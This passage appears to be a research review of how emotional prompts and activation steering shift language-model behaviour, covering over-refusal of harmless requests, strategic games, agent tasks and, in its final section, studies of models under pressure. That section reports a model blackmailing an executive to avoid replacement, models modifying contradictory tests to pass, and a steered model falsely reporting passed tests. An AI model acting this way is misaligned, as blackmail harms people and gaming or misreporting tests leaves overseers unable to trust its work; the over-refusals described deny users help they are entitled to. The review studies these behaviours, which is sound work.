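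The same question applies to the text condition, because all 15 prefixes are both negative and emotional. Refusals may rise after "Your friend Bob is sick" because the prefix lowers valence, or because any emotional statement raises them. A cheerful prefix, such as news that Bob has recovered and is getting married, would distinguish these explanations. The model should refuse less if the two axes explain the effect, but more, as it did with the joy vector, if the shared part explains it.

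## Harmless requests that carry an emotional remark

In Sun and colleagues' experiment with bad-news prefixes, most of the extra refusals were probably of harmless requests, but there was no calm prefix for comparison. *EmoRSS*, which Miao, Ma and colleagues released in October 2026, pairs each emotional remark with a calm one. It also tries to undo the effect of the emotional text with steering, so it compares text and vectors on the same requests and models. However, the vector is used to remove an effect rather than to induce an emotion, and the remarks describe the user's feelings, not the model's.

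### Calm and anxious versions of the same request

Miao and colleagues took 512 requests from four existing collections, half of them harmful and half harmless. Many of the harmless ones sound risky. Each request has two versions with the same task text. The plain version opens with a calm remark, such as "My stomach feels at ease while I describe this." In the emotional version of that remark, the user's stomach is knotted with anxiety. The remarks come in six families of eight pairs each, including named feelings, bodily sensations, muddled thoughts and short agitated sentences.

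As a manipulation check, a human and GPT-4o rated distress on a five-point scale, and the emotional versions scored 2.73 points higher. In a sample of 64 pairs, neither rater found that the remark had changed the task or made it more or less harmful.

Both versions begin with a first-person sentence of similar form, so grammatical form alone is unlikely to explain a difference between them. But every emotional remark expresses distress, which is unpleasant and high in arousal. Excitement or grief might have different effects.

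There is also no version without a remark. Few people mention their stomach before asking a question, and even the calm remark might change how often a model refuses. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, tested models that carry out tasks with tools and included a baseline with no personal information. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of harmless tasks in that baseline, 38.1% after a short bio about work and hobbies, and 46.0% when the bio also included the sentence "I have a mental health condition." More than half of the increase came with the ordinary bio. The disclosure is not an emotional remark, and its added effect was modest in most models and not always statistically reliable. Still, the result shows that neutral details about the user can raise the refusal rate, so a calm remark may not be a neutral baseline.

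### Three measures of a shift toward refusal

The first measure uses the hidden state at the last position before the reply. At each layer, Miao and colleagues trained a probe to tell requests the model refused from those it answered, using only the plain versions. The probe worked best at layer 22 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 25 of Qwen3-8B. Its weights, rescaled to length one, give a refusal direction w, and the projection of a hidden state h on it is

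q = (w · h) / σ

where σ is the spread of w · h across the plain requests. A rise in q means that the state has moved toward those of refused requests.

The second measure, much like Sun and colleagues', is the log-odds of a refusal word against a compliance word at the start of the reply. If g_t is the score the model gives to token t, this is

M = log Σ_refusal exp(g_t) − log Σ_compliance exp(g_t)

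The sums run over two fixed lists of tokens. The third measure is whether the complete reply refuses.

For harmless requests, all three measures moved toward refusal in both models. On Llama, M rose by 0.73, which roughly doubles the odds of a refusal word, and the refusal rate rose from 17.19% to 21.35%. The changes on Qwen were much larger. M rose by 3.23, which multiplies the odds by about 25, and the refusal rate rose from 6.25% to 22.91%.

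The increase in Llama's refusals comes from very few replies. The rates are based on 128 harmless requests held back for validation, and 21.35% is the average of the rates for three collections of unequal size. The separate rates correspond to 9 refusals out of 64, 11 out of 32 and 5 out of 32, which makes 25 out of 128, or 19.5%. If the 17.19% for the calm version stands for 22 out of 128, the anxious remark added only three refusals. Even if no request went from refused to answered, chance would produce such a one-sided result one time in four. On Qwen, the corresponding counts are about 8 and 27, a difference too large to be explained by chance.

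Responses to harmful requests did not shift consistently. Llama complied with none of these requests in either version, so its refusals could not rise, but the two internal measures could have moved and also showed no consistent direction. Qwen's compliance went from 1.56% to 0.52%. Miao and colleagues also cite earlier work in which stress-inducing text raised compliance with harmful requests. Whether emotional text raises or lowers refusals therefore depends on both the text and the request. Arousal alone does not explain the direction, since steering toward high arousal lowered refusals, while these highly aroused remarks raised refusals to harmless requests. The remarks' unpleasantness may have outweighed their arousal.

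*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) suggests why the wording around a harmless request can matter so much. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on safety examples that included stock refusal statements, it relied more on superficial cues and refused harmless requests that only sounded harmful. When the examples contained only the reasons for refusing, it answered such requests and still refused harmful ones. An expression of distress could be another superficial cue, and could most affect requests that the model was already close to refusing.

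### Subtracting the shift

If a remark raises refusals by moving the hidden state in a particular direction, moving the state back should lower them again. Miao and colleagues tested this with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, in this case of 16,384. They selected the 32 features whose directions lie closest to the line of w and called the space these span the refusal subspace. They then measured how much each selected feature changed, on average, between the calm and anxious versions of a request. Combining the features in those proportions gives a vector v, which they subtracted at the chosen layer, at the last position before the reply:

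h′ = h − ρv

Setting ρ = 1 removes the estimated shift without rescaling it. One control moved the state back along w alone, far enough to change q as much as v did. The other used a random vector of the same length as v.

| Condition | Llama: rise in M | Llama: harmless requests refused | Qwen: rise in M | Qwen: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm remark | 0 | 17.19% | 0 | 6.25% |
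| Anxious remark | 0.73 | 21.35% | 3.23 | 22.91% |
| Anxious remark, v subtracted | 0.61 | 18.75% | 2.09 | 17.97% |
| Anxious remark, moved back along w | 0.71 | 21.35% | 3.18 | 18.75% |
| Anxious remark, random direction | 0.75 | 19.53% | 3.40 | 21.09% |

Judging by Llama's refusal rates, subtracting v undoes more than half of the remark's effect, reversing the refusal direction does nothing, and a random vector undoes almost half. The random vector's apparent effect is probably an artefact of averaging. Its refusal rates, 19.53% for Llama and 21.09% for Qwen, correspond to 25 and 27 refusals out of 128, the same counts as without steering. The table therefore seems to mix two ways of averaging. If every request counts equally, subtracting v removes four of Qwen's 27 refusals and perhaps only one of Llama's 25. Changes this small could be due to chance, and *EmoRSS* gives no confidence intervals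 for these rates, so they can't establish which method works best.

The first-word scores are more informative because every request contributes to them, not only the few whose outcome changes. Subtracting v removes 16% of the rise in M on Llama and 35% on Qwen, while the random vector slightly increases it. The effect therefore seems to depend on the direction of v, not just its size.

Moving back along w changes q by as much as subtracting v does, but it hardly changes M. If q determined the first word, the two treatments would have had the same effect. Most of v's effect on the first word must therefore come from parts of the vector that q doesn't measure. The two displacements in the earlier toy example similarly gave the same probe reading but different behaviour.

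Little of the remark's effect appears to go through w. The 32 features account for 30.2% of the shift in q on Llama and 59.0% on Qwen, and removing that portion lowered M by 0.02 and 0.05, respectively. If the effect is proportional, removing the whole shift would lower M by about 0.07 out of 0.73 on Llama and 0.08 out of 3.23 on Qwen. A large enough push along the refusal direction can control refusals. Pushing Llama one standard deviation away from refusal lowered its refusals of calm harmless requests from 17.19% to 6.25%. The remark apparently doesn't move the state far enough along w to have much of this effect.

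The probe may also have picked out the wrong kind of refusal. Llama refuses nearly all the harmful requests and answers most of the harmless ones, so a probe can do well largely by separating harmful requests from harmless ones. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) computed one direction for refusing harmful requests and another for refusing harmless ones (over-refusal) in Llama-3.1-8B, using requests without emotional remarks. At layer 17, the cosine between them was 0.41, so they overlap only partly. The over-refusal direction also differed between tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis. Removing the direction for refusing harmful requests cut over-refusal from 55% to 25%, while steering adapted to each task eliminated it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, with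 typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6.

A single average over varied requests and remarks is therefore likely to miss much of the shift in each one. Subtracting it at one layer and position also leaves the remark in the context, where later layers can still attend to it. If the average included harmful requests, whose shift had no consistent direction, the vector would be weaker still. The 16% and 35% thus apply to one particular vector, and a better one might remove more of the remark's effect.

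For their main evaluation, Miao and colleagues used much larger multiples of v, 20 on Llama and 10 on Qwen. Refusals of anxious harmless requests then fell to 7.29% on both models, while compliance with harmful requests stayed at zero on Llama and rose from 0.52% to 2.08% on Qwen. On Llama, 7.29% is far below the 17.19% for calm requests, so the amplified vector must be doing more than cancelling the effect of anxiety, and Miao and colleagues caution against reading these stronger interventions as exact cancellation. The vector may make the model less inclined to refuse in general. Applying it to the calm requests would help test this, because a vector specific to anxiety should leave those refusals largely unchanged.

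### Refusing and consoling

A reply to an anxious user can offer comfort without doing the task, whether or not it also refuses. In one example, the user asks how to construct a fictional narrative that may resemble a deception. Llama gives several pieces of writing advice after a calm remark, but after an anxious one it refuses and suggests talking to a mental health professional or a trusted person.

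To classify refusals, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026, *You Shouldn't Have Asked*) record whether a reply delivers what the user asked for, whatever it claims to do. If it does not, they separately record whether it expresses empathy. Miao and colleagues adapted this scheme to sort replies to the 128 anxious harmless requests into direct answers, empathetic answers, empathetic deflections and refusals. By this count, Llama left 30 requests unanswered and Qwen left 18.

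These numbers don't match the refusal scores. Llama had 25 scored refusals, so at least five of its unanswered requests weren't scored as refusals. Qwen had 27, so at least nine of its scored refusals were annotated as answers. *EmoRSS* doesn't specify how it scores refusals, but a method that looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" would count a reply as a refusal even if the model expressed sympathy that way and then answered. Qwen gave 61 empathetic answers, nearly half of its replies, so part of the rise in its refusal rate from 6.25% to 22.91% may come from sympathetic answers scored as refusals.

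The first-word measure has a similar weakness. "I'm sorry to hear that" and "I'm sorry, but I can't" begin with the same word, so a higher M could reflect a stronger tendency to console as well as to refuse. This would also complicate the reversal experiment, since a vector that lowers M might be removing sympathy.

The annotated replies suggest that the amplified vector makes the models answer more requests but also removes the acknowledgement of the user's feelings from some answers. The number of answered requests rose from 98 to 112 on Llama, a gain of 10.9 percentage points (95% interval 5.5 to 17.2), and from 110 to 119 on Qwen, a gain of 7.0 points (95% interval 3.1 to 11.7). Both intervals exclude zero, so the models do complete more tasks at this strength. But 9 of Llama's 30 empathetic answers and 18 of Qwen's 61 became direct answers without that acknowledgement.

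Other studies define refusal differently. The judge that Maskey and colleagues use counts a reply as an indirect refusal if it suggests alternatives without answering the original question. Many consoling replies would meet that definition, so over-refusal rates from studies with different judges aren't directly comparable.

*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) measures more directly how often models console users instead of helping them. Raters ignore the purely supportive sentences in a reply and check whether the rest helps with the request. When scenarios combined distress with a practical constraint, 26.2% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies failed this test, compared with 13.8% when there was only a constraint. The scenarios differed in other ways, so distress may not account for the whole gap. Across seven frontier models, the failure rate with distress was 0.9%. The tendency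 to comfort users without helping them may therefore be much weaker in larger models than in the two small ones that Miao and colleagues tested. Outright refusal, which Yildirim found with Claude Opus 4.5, is a separate problem.

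## Strategic games and multi-step agent tasks

An agent is a language model that a program calls repeatedly, feeding back the results of its earlier actions. An induced emotion could fade over these calls or carry over from one decision to the next. Four studies from 2026 provide evidence on this, two mainly using activation steering and two adding text. They use different models, tasks and scores, so any of these, rather than the method of induction, may explain differences between their results.

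### Emotion vectors in strategic games

In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) steered 23 open models, none with more than about 4 billion weights. They derived their vectors from 241 short descriptions of events that made ordinary people angry, happy, afraid, disgusted, sad or surprised. They kept only descriptions whose emotion at least 80% of readers agreed on, and used GPT-5.2 to rewrite these in a uniform style. A classifier given only the mix of parts of speech identified the emotion correctly 27% of the time, compared with 17% by chance, so grammar reveals little about the emotion. Topic could still reveal a lot, as it did in Fan's gratitude texts.

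To get a vector, Lin and colleagues contrast the texts for one emotion with those for the other five, centre the results, and take the first principal component. If centring subtracts the average over the emotion's own texts, it removes what those texts have in common, which may include the emotion itself, and the component then captures how the texts differ from one another. The researchers add the vector at every token in the middle third of the layers, with strengths from 0.6 to 1.5.

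The models played seven games from economics. In the trust game, one player decides how much to send to another, who may return some of it. In the escalation game, bidders keep raising their bids to avoid losing what they have already committed. Lin and colleagues drew scenarios from records of the board game Diplomacy and the video game StarCraft II, and had a model invent others set in various occupations. They also removed emotional words from the answer options.

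Two scores summarise the results. If y₀ is the unsteered choice, y the steered choice and R the range of possible answers, then

total shift = average of |y − y₀| / R

human-like shift = average of d(y − y₀) / R

where d is +1 or −1 if human studies predict that the emotion raises or lowers the behaviour, and 0 if they predict neither. Suppose steering changes 18 of 100 yes-or-no choices, 10 in the predicted direction and 8 against it. The total shift is 0.18 and the human-like shift only 0.02.

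When the models write out their reasoning before answering, the total shift averages 0.26 across the 23 models and the human-like shift averages 0.03. Random vectors also produce a total shift of 0.26, and in every model they move choices slightly more than the emotion vectors do, so the size of the total shift is not evidence of an emotional effect. The human-like shift is better evidence, because random vectors produce a human-like shift of only 0.003. The 0.03 average also understates the agreement with people, since d is 0 for nearly half of the game-emotion combinations.

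But in four of the five highest-scoring models, more than half of the human-like shift comes from one behaviour, responding to ultimatum offers. Human studies predict more rejections under anger, disgust, fear and sadness, so a vector that made a model reject more offers would score well for any of these emotions.

The manipulation check gives limited evidence that steering induced the intended emotions. Lin and colleagues steered one layer of the Qwen2.5 models at a time and asked the model to pick its emotion from seven options. At strength 1, the target emotion ranked first at 20 of 88 layers for anger, 3 for happiness and none for the other four. Much higher strengths raised the count for anger to 29, but the counts for fear, disgust and surprise never exceeded 7. The check didn't test the method used in the games, which applied weaker steering to many layers at once.

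The strengths were probably also too low for some models. PsySET needed strengths of at least 1,000 at two layers of Gemma3-4B, while Lin and colleagues multiplied a principal component, which normally has length one, by at most 1.5. Gemma3-4B showed no human-like shift, as expected if the steering was negligible. But without written reasoning, its total shift was almost the same at the lowest strength (0.227) as at the highest (0.228). If the vector caused a shift that large, the shift should depend on the strength, so it may come from some other difference between the steered and unsteered runs.

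Lin and colleagues also tested whether the effects persist when answers are sampled randomly. Of 378 combinations of Qwen2.5 model, game, emotion and strength, 68% differed significantly from the unsteered baseline, and 19% changed direction between repeats. The shifts are therefore fairly repeatable for the same prompts, but this test doesn't establish whether they would persist if the scenario were reworded. The comparison is again with no steering rather than with a random vector.

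Written reasoning increased the total shift in 18 of the 23 models, which agrees with Tak and colleagues' finding that thinking makes models more sensitive to induced emotion. Lin and colleagues suggest that reasoning gives an early bias more opportunities to build up. However, reasoning also raised the average effect of random vectors, from 0.23 to 0.26, and left the human-like shift almost unchanged. Reasoning may therefore make models more sensitive to disturbance in general.

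### E-STEER and a three-part agent

In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun and colleagues steer valence, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control) separately, with a method named E-STEER. They adjust sparse-autoencoder features at layer 17 of Qwen3-8B. To find the features for each axis, they ran pairs of prompts with the same task but different assigned emotions, took the 50 features whose activity changed most, and kept those that changed consistently. In simplified form, the steered state is

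h′ = h + α‖h‖ Σ (δᵢ / δ_max) uᵢ

where uᵢ is the direction for one axis, with length one, and δᵢ is the chosen setting on a scale from −10 to 10. If α is 1 and δ_max is 10, a setting of +3 adds a vector 30% as long as the hidden state. Since the features come from prompts that assign an emotion, they may partly encode the response to such an instruction, as PsySET's GoEmotions vectors seemed to.

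The agent has a planner, a decider that checks plans and picks the final answer, and an executor that uses tools. Its tasks include questions that require facts from several documents. All the percentages below are relative, so a gain of 28% could mean a rise from 25% to 32% of tasks.

| Measure | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executable plans | Most at −3: 33.2% above neutral | Most at −3: 0.3% above neutral | Positive settings 79.8% above negative ones |
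| Frequency of replanning | Lowest at +6: 23.2% below neutral | Lowest at +3: 46.0% below neutral | Positive settings 37.6% below negative ones |
| Tasks solved | Most at −3: 16.0% above neutral | Most at +3: 16.7% above neutral | Most at +3: 28.0% above neutral |

The decider chose the answer with the highest execution confidence most often at +3 on each axis. Execution changed least, probably because using a tool leaves little room for judgment.

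Mildly negative valence gave the best plans and the most solved tasks, but mildly positive valence gave the most consistent final choices. Sun and colleagues attribute such mismatches to how the agent's parts interact. Chance could also contribute. They report the best of several settings on each axis, and the best of several noisy results tends to look better than the neutral result even if steering does nothing.

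Success fell toward both ends of all three scales. Sun and colleagues compare this with the inverted U of human performance, which peaks at moderate arousal, but the decline could also occur because strong steering along almost any direction eventually damages output. They ran a control with random features on a test of logical reasoning, but not on the agent tasks. In the reasoning test, accuracy varied by 34.1% across valence settings with the selected features and by 3.4% with random ones, which suggests that the effect depends on which features are steered and not only on how strongly.

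They had no prompt baseline either. Sun and colleagues compared E-STEER with prompts only on the tone of short stories, by correlating the requested settings with an automatic rating of the text. E-STEER scored 0.98 for valence, 0.98 for arousal and 0.92 for dominance, and prompts scored 0.94, 0.90 and 0.78. Prompts therefore controlled valence almost as well as E-STEER, and might have had similar effects on planning. The ratings are less reliable for arousal and dominance, where the rater's correlation with human labels was only about 0.5, compared with 0.85 for valence.

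### An angry vignette before a card game

Ho and colleagues induce emotion with text and then have the model make 100 decisions. The model itself writes a vignette of about 100 words that doesn't name the emotion, and this vignette serves as its answer when asked how it is feeling. In one angry example, a friend loses a job to someone who contributed nothing, and colleagues watch but say nothing.

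The model then plays the Iowa Gambling Task, a psychological test with four decks of cards. Two decks pay $100 a card but lose money in the long run because of large penalties. The other two pay $50 a card but make a profit in the long run. The score is the number of cards drawn from the good decks minus the number from the bad ones, so switching one choice from a bad deck to a good one raises it by two points.

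Ho and colleagues built three agents around each of four models: GPT-oss-20b, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. The Query agent sees a list of all past outcomes. The ReAct agent writes a short line of reasoning before each choice. The Reflexion agent keeps a brief memory of lessons and revises it as it plays. Its learning curve was the closest to people's.

The manipulation check included ratings of valence and arousal and also asked readers to name the emotion in a vignette. Language models chose the intended emotion from four options 96% of the time, and three human readers did so 95% of the time. The vignettes are therefore clear without a label, but the ratings and the naming task test only the text, not the model's state when it picks a card.

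Anger had no reliable average effect. Ho and colleagues report 48 comparisons of angry and neutral play, and only two are statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. Both are for the ReAct agent with Qwen3-4B, whose profit fell from 17.9% to −0.4% of its starting money.

With 18 games per condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. For the Reflexion agents, it could reliably detect only a change of at least three or four choices in a block of 20. Anger may have had a small effect. Profit was lower under anger in ten of the twelve combinations of model and agent, and averaged about six percentage points lower across all twelve. If anger did nothing and the twelve results were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, but the results aren't fully independent because the same models and game settings recur.

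The effects on how the agents explore are clearer, but they differ in direction. Ho and colleagues recorded when an agent first chose the same deck three times in a row. Anger made the Query agent reach this point about 11 rounds sooner with Qwen2.5-7B, but later with GPT-oss-20b. After 20 rounds spent mostly on bad decks, the angry Reflexion agent with GPT-oss-20b switched to good decks less than the neutral one did. None of these changes consistently led to better or worse scores later.

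### An emotional sentence before a question

*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the smallest emotional prompt, adding one sentence about the user's feelings before questions from six standard tests, including mathematics, medicine and social reasoning. GPT-4o wrote the sentences, which are five to eight words long, such as "I feel like crying over this mess." The tasks have a single step, so they serve here as a baseline for the effect of an emotional remark without a sequence of decisions.

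In most cases, accuracy barely changed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the four models scored 94% to 95% without an emotional remark. Adding one lowered accuracy by an average of 0.25 percentage points across the models and six emotions. Nearly all of the drop came from GPT-OSS, which lost about one point; the other three models lost 0.01 on average. Paraphrasing the prompt lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 7.8 points, so a study that rewrites a question in an emotional style could mistake an effect of the rewriting for an effect of emotion.

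The remarks had more varied effects on SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about people's motives and reactions, but no emotion consistently helped or hurt. Changing "I am angry" to "I am extremely angry" made little difference on medical questions, and sentences written by people had similar effects to those written by GPT-4o. Zhao and colleagues also trained a small network to choose an emotion for each question. Its choices did at least as well as the average fixed emotion on all five tests they tried, so some of the small gains and losses seem to depend on the question.

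There was no manipulation check, so the remarks may have changed the models' states without affecting accuracy, or they may have hardly changed those states. Accuracy is also a narrow measure of the remarks' effects. In *EmoRSS*, anxious remarks of similar length greatly increased Qwen3-8B's refusal score on harmless requests.

### Comparing the four results

| Study | Induction | Whose emotion | Manipulation check | Task | Size and direction of effect |
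|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Vectors in the middle third of layers | That of people describing events | Self-report, Qwen2.5 only | Seven strategic games | Total shift 0.26, same as random vectors; 0.03 in the human direction |
| Sun and colleagues (E-STEER) | Features at layer 17 | The model's, as assigned in the source prompts | Automatic ratings of stories | Planning, deciding and using tools | 16% to 28% more tasks solved at the best mild setting; fewer at the extremes |
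| Ho and colleagues | Vignette of about 100 words | The model's, in its own words | Ratings and labels of the vignettes | 100 rounds of a card game | 2 of 48 tests significant; effects on exploration differ in sign |
| Zhao and colleagues | One sentence | The user's | None | Single questions | −0.25 points in mathematics; mixed signs elsewhere |

Steering appears to have larger effects than prompting here, but the comparison is weak. In the games, random vectors produce as large a total shift as emotion vectors. E-STEER's gains are for settings chosen after the results were known, and the prompts in the two text studies don't tell the model to have an emotion. In Tak and colleagues' one-shot gambles, the prompt did tell the model to have an emotion, and prompting had a larger effect than steering.

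The contrast between role assignment and vignettes bears on the inference hypothesis. A vignette that names no emotion gives the model no request to comply with, so the hypothesis predicts the mostly null result that Ho and colleagues found. The support is modest because the result has other possible explanations. Ho and colleagues mainly tested anger, whereas fear had the strongest effect in the gambles. An agent that learns from 100 outcomes also has better grounds for its choices than its opening mood.

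### Persistence over many steps

In the card game, the vignette appears once, and nearly everything after it concerns cards. The Query agent's history grows by about ten words a round, so after ten rounds it is as long as the vignette, and by the end it is ten times as long. Attention averages over the context, so each new entry can reduce the vignette's share of attention. This could explain why anger affected early exploration in some agents but not later scores, although learning from wins and losses would produce the same pattern.

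Role assignments weaken in a similar way. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews a study that found significant drift from instructions within eight rounds of conversation. One suggested cause is declining attention to the system prompt. The rate of drift varies by model. In *ContextEcho* (2026), which covers long coding sessions, some models drifted from their usual assistant manner almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all.

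Long-running agents also rewrite their context. The Reflexion agent is prompted to write concise strategies to memory and is shown only the last three rounds, so anger would enter that memory only if the model wrote it there. If it didn't, an agent that discarded its opening messages would lose the vignette. But rewriting doesn't necessarily return a model to neutral. *ContextEcho* reports that compaction, in which a summary replaces earlier text, did not reliably reset the drift. A mood that had already affected the text might therefore persist after the words that induced it were removed.

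The experimenter adds a steering vector again at every token, so it doesn't recede into the earlier context as a conversation grows. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) compares steering with a system prompt over 20 turns on Qwen3-8B, using five concepts that were not emotions. It scores each method by the share of replies that both express the concept and remain fluent.

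| Method | First turn | Last turn |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 91% | 71% |
| Best steering method | 93% | 80% |
| Mean-difference vector | 36% | 10% |

Prompting and steering deteriorate for different reasons. Prompted replies stayed fluent but lost the concept. With the best steering method, the share of replies that expressed the concept rose from 95% to 98%, so the decline came from a loss of fluency. The mean-difference vector, the most common type in emotion research, made the model repeat itself. Steered text stays in the conversation, so the model responds to its own earlier steered replies while the vector steers it in the same direction again.

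*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B away from unwanted traits and found a similar drawback to constant steering. The shift along the vector stayed the same from turn to turn, but when the steering countered dismissiveness, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn. The share stayed below 5% when the steering countered dishonesty. If an agent's decisions change late in a steered task, experimenters therefore have to rule out a gradual breakdown of its text as the explanation.

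Steering doesn't always have to continue throughout a reply. Zhu and Zhu steered OLMo 3 7B toward refusal only at the last token of the prompt, and the model wrote "Sorry" and completed the refusal without further steering. Across a test of harmful requests, steering only a short opening stretch kept most of the effect of steering the whole reply. The altered opening influences the text that follows, much as an emotional prompt would. An angry opening could carry over to an agent's next call only if the program keeps that text.

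Emotions also fade at different rates. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* used probes to track the user's emotion over the first 400 tokens of a reply, and could detect negative emotions for longer than positive ones. A happy remark and an angry one that start out equally strong may therefore differ in strength a few paragraphs later, whereas two steering vectors applied at constant strength would remain equally strong.

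A mood fades over time and responds to events. Neither a single vignette nor a constant vector imitates this well, so some agent designers store the emotion outside the model. *Sentipolis* (2026) gives simulated people an emotional state that decays with a fixed half-life, and updates it after each turn of conversation and when the agent reflects on its memories. With a half-life of five steps, for example, an anger of 0.8 would fall to 0.4 after five steps and 0.2 after ten, unless a new event raised it. In *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026), an agent that carried its state forward recovered gradually after a hostile exchange, while a version that recomputed its emotion from scratch at each turn did not.

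Experimenters could use the card game to separate the effect of how long an induction lasts from the effect of the method used. They could repeat the vignette before every choice in one condition and apply an anger vector only during the first round in another. If the repeated vignette changed later choices and the brief vector did not, the difference between the text and steering studies would be due more to whether the induction was repeated than to how the emotion was induced.

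## Blackmail and cheating in models under pressure

A model that learns it will be replaced, or that keeps failing a test, may blackmail someone or fake a result. Four small studies bear on whether something like desperation contributes to this, and whether calming the model would help. Two are forum posts about a single model each, and the forum's filter rejected one of them under a rule against text written with a language model's help. None of the four tests both calming text and a calm vector on the same scenario, so the two methods can only be compared across studies.

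### Blackmail by Gemma 3 12B

One forum post describes a case study of Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. The model plays an AI assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that an executive is having an affair. It uses the affair for blackmail in about two-thirds of runs and sends only honest emails in the rest. The prompt is the same in every run, so the outcomes differ only because tokens are sampled randomly.

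The experimenter built a "desperate versus calm" emotion vector from 20 pairs of sentences, each pair describing one situation desperately and then calmly. They added multiples of the vector at layer 16 of 48 and recorded whether the output still made sense.

| Vector | Multiple | Runs with blackmail | Runs with coherent text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward calm | 2 | 0% | 73% |
| Toward calm | 1 | 13% | 100% |
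| None | – | 67% | 100% |
| Toward desperation | 1 | 80% | 80% |
| Toward desperation | 2 | 0% | 7% |
| Four random vectors | 2 | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with 15 runs per condition. If so, steering toward calm reduced blackmail from 10 runs to 2, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. Steering toward desperation raised it only from 10 runs to 12, which could easily be chance. The evidence that steering toward desperation increases blackmail is much weaker than the evidence that steering toward calm reduces it.

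At double strength, the calm vector left most of the text coherent, while random vectors of the same size made it incoherent. That suggests the calm vector does something more specific than disturb the model. The random vectors' 0% blackmail rate isn't evidence about conduct, because a model that writes nonsense can't blackmail anyone. The case study didn't test a random vector at single strength, where the calm result is clearest. It also didn't measure the tone of the emails or try a calming prompt, so it's unclear whether tone and conduct changed together and whether a prompt would have had the same effect as the vector.

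### Why a readable signal may not control the behaviour

The experimenter also looked for a direction that represents the decision itself. Using about 180 runs, they trained a probe at each layer to tell runs that ended in blackmail from runs that didn't. At the point where the model's leverage first came up in its reasoning, no probe could do this reliably. By the end of the reasoning, the best probes reached an AUROC of about 0.74, meaning they ranked a random blackmail run above a random non-blackmail run about 74% of the time.

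Steering against this direction at three layers left the blackmail rate between 53% and 60%, too close to 67% to count as an effect. Removing the direction from every layer brought blackmail to 0%, but all 15 runs collapsed into repeated junk tokens. Removing a random direction also broke the model in three out of five cases.

The late timing suggests one reason a direction might predict a decision without controlling it. Suppose one entry of the hidden state, x₁, determines the choice, and the model then records that choice in another entry, x₂. A probe trained on the later states will find x₂, which matches the choice perfectly. Subtracting x₂ changes the probe's reading but not the choice, which x₁ has already determined. *Representation Without Control* (2026) makes the general point that a readable signal may have no causal connection to a model's output.

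A direction may also have too little influence on the model's output to be useful. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that steering worked best for concepts that the model's own output step could decode from the hidden state, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. A more complex probe could decode other concepts, but adding their directions had no effect. But in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a vector made a Llama model name the first letter of a word with 96% accuracy, although the output step could decode the answer from the hidden state only 5% of the time.

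It is still odd that the decision direction failed in Gemma, because its cosine with the desperation direction is about 0.75. Moving a state one unit along the decision direction also moves it 0.75 units along the desperation direction. If only desperation mattered, and the layer and strength were the same, steering against the decision direction should have three-quarters of the calm vector's effect in log-odds, which would reduce blackmail from 67% to about 23%. The experimenter used different layers and scales for the two directions, which may explain the gap. Otherwise, much of the desperation vector's effect on blackmail must come from the part of it that the decision direction lacks.

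### A direction for tasks that go badly

*Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) describes a direction that predicts cheating and, in at least one model, also controls it. It is the largest of the four studies, with three open models of 20 to 31 billion weights. Each model wrote stories about 50 tasks, such as tuning an old piano or recovering data from a damaged backup, going either well or badly. The stories contained no cheating, and the instructions ruled out emotional words. The researchers call the mean difference between the two kinds of story the task badness vector.

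As a check, the researchers told each model how many times its fix had failed and how many seconds the test had taken. The reading on the vector rose with the number of failures, up to about ten, but not with the number of seconds.

Qwen3.6-27B was then given a programming task whose tests contradict each other, and told not to modify the tests, which would count as cheating. Over the ten turns before the first edit, the reading rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the hidden state's length, while it hardly rose in runs without cheating. This rise distinguished cheating runs from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.77, about as well as the probe in Gemma 3 12B predicted blackmail. But 73% of the honest runs at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated, so no particular level triggered cheating.

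This direction had a large effect when the researchers subtracted it, unlike the decision direction in Gemma. The table shows the results for vectors a quarter as long as the hidden state.

| Direction subtracted | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Random | No change |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task is impossible | 80% |
| Task is hard but progressing | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |
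| Task badness, mood part only | 33% |
| Task badness, remainder only | 70% |

The mood part is the part of the vector that a combination of 53 emotion directions can reproduce. It makes up 34% of the vector's squared length, and the researchers rescaled it and the remainder to equal length before steering with them. The mood part reduced cheating the most, which is good evidence that something related to distress contributes. The remainder, which partly overlaps with the direction for impossible tasks, also reduced cheating. Even nostalgia had some effect, so part of the reduction may not be specific to distress.

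When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues added the vector on a second task, cheating rose from 41% to 87%, and the model wrote more about going in circles and having no other way to pass. When they subtracted the vector at the strength in the table, the model still recognised that the tests were contradictory, but it kept submitting honest fixes for longer.

Doubling that strength eliminated cheating by making the model misjudge its results. In 13 of 20 runs, it reported that a test had passed just after reading that it had failed, and a model that believes it has succeeded has no reason to cheat. Counting only cheating would make this look like the best setting. A solvable version of the task didn't reveal the problem either, because the model completed it in all 20 runs and so was right to believe it had passed.

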